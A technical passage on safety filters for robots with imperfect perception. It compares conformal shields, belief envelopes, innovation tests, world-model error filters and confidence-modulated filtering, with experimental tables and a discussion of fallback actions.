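Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible states from a camera image. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the aircraft-taxiing problem, using images from a simulated wheeled robot. Their network sorts each image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading. Calibration then adds combinations until the set contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95% or 99%. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

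This resembles the support-based shield, except that the set comes from one image and leaves out unlikely states. It needs no model of how images arise and no belief update, but it also does not use information from earlier images.

The researchers could not prove that each allowed action is safe with the chosen probability, because the calibration images come from randomly chosen placements or actions, while the shielded system visits a different mix of states. They propose recalibrating repeatedly with the shield switched on, but leave this to future work.

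Scarbro and Mangal later compared this shield with their belief envelope using the 2025 perception data, so the envelope's results differ from those on their own TaxiNet benchmark. The table shows each shield at the setting with the fewest failures.

| Shield and sensor errors | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, ordinary | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Envelope, ordinary | 32% | 46% | 22% |
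| Conformal, worst case | 15.5% | 84% | 0.5% |
| Envelope, worst case | 39% | 41% | 20% |

The conformal shield had far fewer failures, mainly because it stopped most runs. Among the ordinary runs that did not get stuck, 86% failed with the conformal shield, compared with 59% with the envelope. At a lower confidence level, the conformal shield finished 25% of runs safely, but nearly all the others failed. A filter with a single belief finished 38% of runs safely at its best setting.

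Much of the difference comes from whether the shield uses history. Three ambiguous images in a row can together identify a state, but a shield that treats each image separately has to block an action whenever one image is unclear. The experiment assumed no shift between calibration and deployment, so it does not show how either shield performs under such a shift.

### Testing the innovations

During operation, a robot can check its belief by comparing predicted measurements with actual ones, since it can no longer compare the belief with the true state. For a Kalman filter, the standard check computes e²/S, where e is the innovation (the measurement minus its prediction) and S is the innovation's predicted variance. For several measurements at once, this becomes eᵀS⁻¹e. If the model is correct, the result follows a chi-square distribution, and for a single measurement it exceeds 6.63 1% of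 the time.

The robot estimated its distance to a wall at 2.0 m and then got a reading of 1.0 m. The innovation is −1 m and its predicted variance is 0.05 m², so the ratio of the squared innovation to its variance is 20. If the model were correct, a ratio at least that large would occur about once in 130,000 readings. Without this test, the controller would have no indication that something was wrong.

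Large jumps are easy to detect, but a moderate error in the spread takes longer to detect. The table shows the average number of readings until the first alarm, assuming independent innovations.

| True spread of the innovations | 1% false alarms per reading | One false alarm per hour at 10 readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 100 | 36,000 |
| 1.5 times the prediction | 12 | 190 |
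| 2 times the prediction | 5 | 28 |

Adding up the ratios over a window makes the test more sensitive. For 20 readings and a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold for the sum is 37.6. If the true spread is 1.5 times the predicted spread, the sum exceeds this threshold about two times in three, whereas a test on a single reading raises an alarm only 9% of the time. However, a sudden fault can take longer to detect, because the window still contains normal readings from before the fault.

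When the sensor is poor, most of the innovation that the test measures is sensor noise. Suppose the computed standard deviation of the position is 3 cm, the true one is 6 cm, and that of the sensor noise is 30 cm. This error raises the real risk from the 1% limit to 12%, but it widens the innovations by only 1.5%. Even if the innovations are independent, the test would need about 12,000 readings, or 20 minutes at ten per second, for a 50% chance of detecting the error.

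Some errors never produce large innovations, because the prediction and the measurement share them. If a range finder always reads 10 cm too long and the robot has no other source of position, its distance estimate soon becomes 10 cm too long as well, so the next reading agrees with the prediction.

A shared error can make an overconfident belief look too cautious. In the earlier example, half of a range finder's error variance came from a constant offset, but the controller treated all of it as independent noise. Once the estimate has absorbed the offset, the squared innovations are only half as large as predicted. A designer who sees this might reduce the assumed noise, which would make the belief even more overconfident.

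### Why glare raises no alarm

At the crossing, glare makes the sensor repeat its first reading. After one "clear" reading, the controller's model gives an 82% probability that the next will also be "clear", and after two, 89%, so a short run of identical readings is not suspicious. The probability of an unbroken run falls below 1% only at 44 readings, but the robot crosses after three.

A record of many crossings is more informative. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, two readings of the same crossing should disagree in 18% of cases. If it is right only 80% of the time, they should disagree in 32%, and about 40 pairs give a 50% chance of detecting the difference at a 1% false-alarm rate. Permanent glare would also be detectable, because the readings would never disagree, and a 90% accurate sensor has a less than 1% chance of producing 24 pairs without a disagreement. But a designer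 could easily mistake that agreement for a sign of an unusually good sensor. Occasional glare would barely change the record.

A second sensor that glare does not affect is a better check. If it is also right 90% of the time, it contradicts a false "clear" from the camera in nine cases out of ten. Two working sensors also disagree fairly often, so the robot needs several readings from the second sensor before it can tell which one is wrong.

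### Reacting to a world model's failed predictions

Learned world models usually come without a reliable covariance for their predictions. Cao and Bansal therefore judge each new error against the model's own recent errors. Their filter, which noticed the slippery patch that other methods missed, works as follows:

1. It predicts the next latent state, waits for the next camera image and encodes it.
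2. The distance between the predicted and the encoded state is the prediction error.
3. The adaptive conformal rule turns recent errors into a radius around the next prediction. Separate calibration runs set a maximum for this radius.
4. The filter searches within the radius for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the fallback policy takes over.

At the start, with no recent errors to go by, the filter uses the maximum radius.

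The accompanying theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings from Cao and Bansal's robot-arm simulation, the limit for a 100-step run is 47% of the steps, and this limit holds with only 95% probability. The theorem does not directly limit how often accidents happen. Cao and Bansal state that the method has no formal safety guarantee, and the support for it comes from their experiments.

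In hardware tests, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with four filters, for a total of 480 runs. When the tomato was jerked out of the pan, the new filter still prevented many failures, as did the filter by Seo and colleagues, which relies on disagreement between predictors. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter's search took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 18 or less for the others, but this was fast enough for a robot making 15 decisions per second.

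In the simulation, the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the predictions were deliberately mismatched, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the arm. The arm completed more tasks with Cao and Bansal's filter.

This check can fail in the same way as the innovation test. It compares two latent states, and the encoder computes one of them partly from the other. If the camera does not show the danger, as with the temperature of the wax in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the prediction can match the observation perfectly while the pan overheats.

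### Letting confidence set the caution

An older approach makes confidence part of the belief. In 2018, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues gave a robot a model of a walking person, with a parameter for how closely the person's movements follow the model. The robot kept a belief about this parameter. When the person moved unexpectedly, the robot's confidence in the model fell, so it predicted a wider range of movements and kept farther away.

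Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, use confidence in the driving policy instead. A separate network learns to reconstruct the laser scans on which the policy was trained, and a poor reconstruction means the scene is unfamiliar. The quality of the reconstruction determines how much of its remaining clearance the car may use up in one step, from 8% in unfamiliar scenes to 55% in familiar ones.

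The tests used simulated race cars, with 60 laps per method. The filter always assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05. In half the tests, the real value was 0.6, as on a slippery road.

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, low grip | Lap time, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always cautious (8%) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (55%) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
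| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adaptive filter was as safe as the cautious one and slightly faster. But its monitor cannot detect friction. The filter became cautious at sharp corners because the policy had trained only on gentle ones, and sharp corners happen to be where a slippery road is most dangerous. Borquez and Fisac point this out. A policy with more varied training would probably be confident at those corners, and the filter would then be permissive where its friction assumption fails.

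### What happens after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the system can do something safer. Before the robot enters the crossing, it can wait, which is safe whether the crossing is clear or blocked. Halfway across, it could stop, reverse or drive on, but which is safe depends on the hidden state. The robot would have to choose using the same belief that the alarm suggests may be wrong. Cruise's taxi faced this problem when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

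Many papers leave the choice of fallback open. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another reading, going straight, halting or alerting a human, but put the choice outside the scope of their work. The choice matters a great deal for the TaxiNet comparison, where 85.5% of the conformal shield's runs ended stuck. If the fallback failed in 10% of stuck runs, total failures would be 21% for the conformal shield and 37% for the envelope. If it failed in more than about half of them, the conformal shield would be more dangerous than the envelope. Encounters that Hu's classifier places outside the trusted inference region also need a fallback.

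Where papers do specify a fallback, it often depends on the model that has just failed. Cao and Bansal's fallback policy learned to avoid danger inside the same world model whose errors trigger the fallback. In their tests, pulling the arm back was usually still a good idea, but nothing guarantees this for other tasks. They also note that the calibration runs may not include recovery movements, which would break exchangeability just when the filter takes over.

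Borquez and Fisac's car falls back on braking, with the wheels straight or turned fully to one side. The filter uses normal friction to calculate whether the car has room to brake this way. If tyre grip limits the braking, the real stopping distance at a friction of 0.6 is 1.75 times the calculated distance.

A designer can reduce this dependence by requiring the fallback to be safe in every state that is still possible, not just the likely ones, as a support-based shield does. Waiting at the kerb meets this requirement. A vehicle already in traffic may have no such fallback, so the alarm has to come while one is still available. At one false alarm per hour, the innovation test takes an average of 2.8 seconds to detect that the spread has doubled, and a car at 10 m/s travels 28 m in that time.
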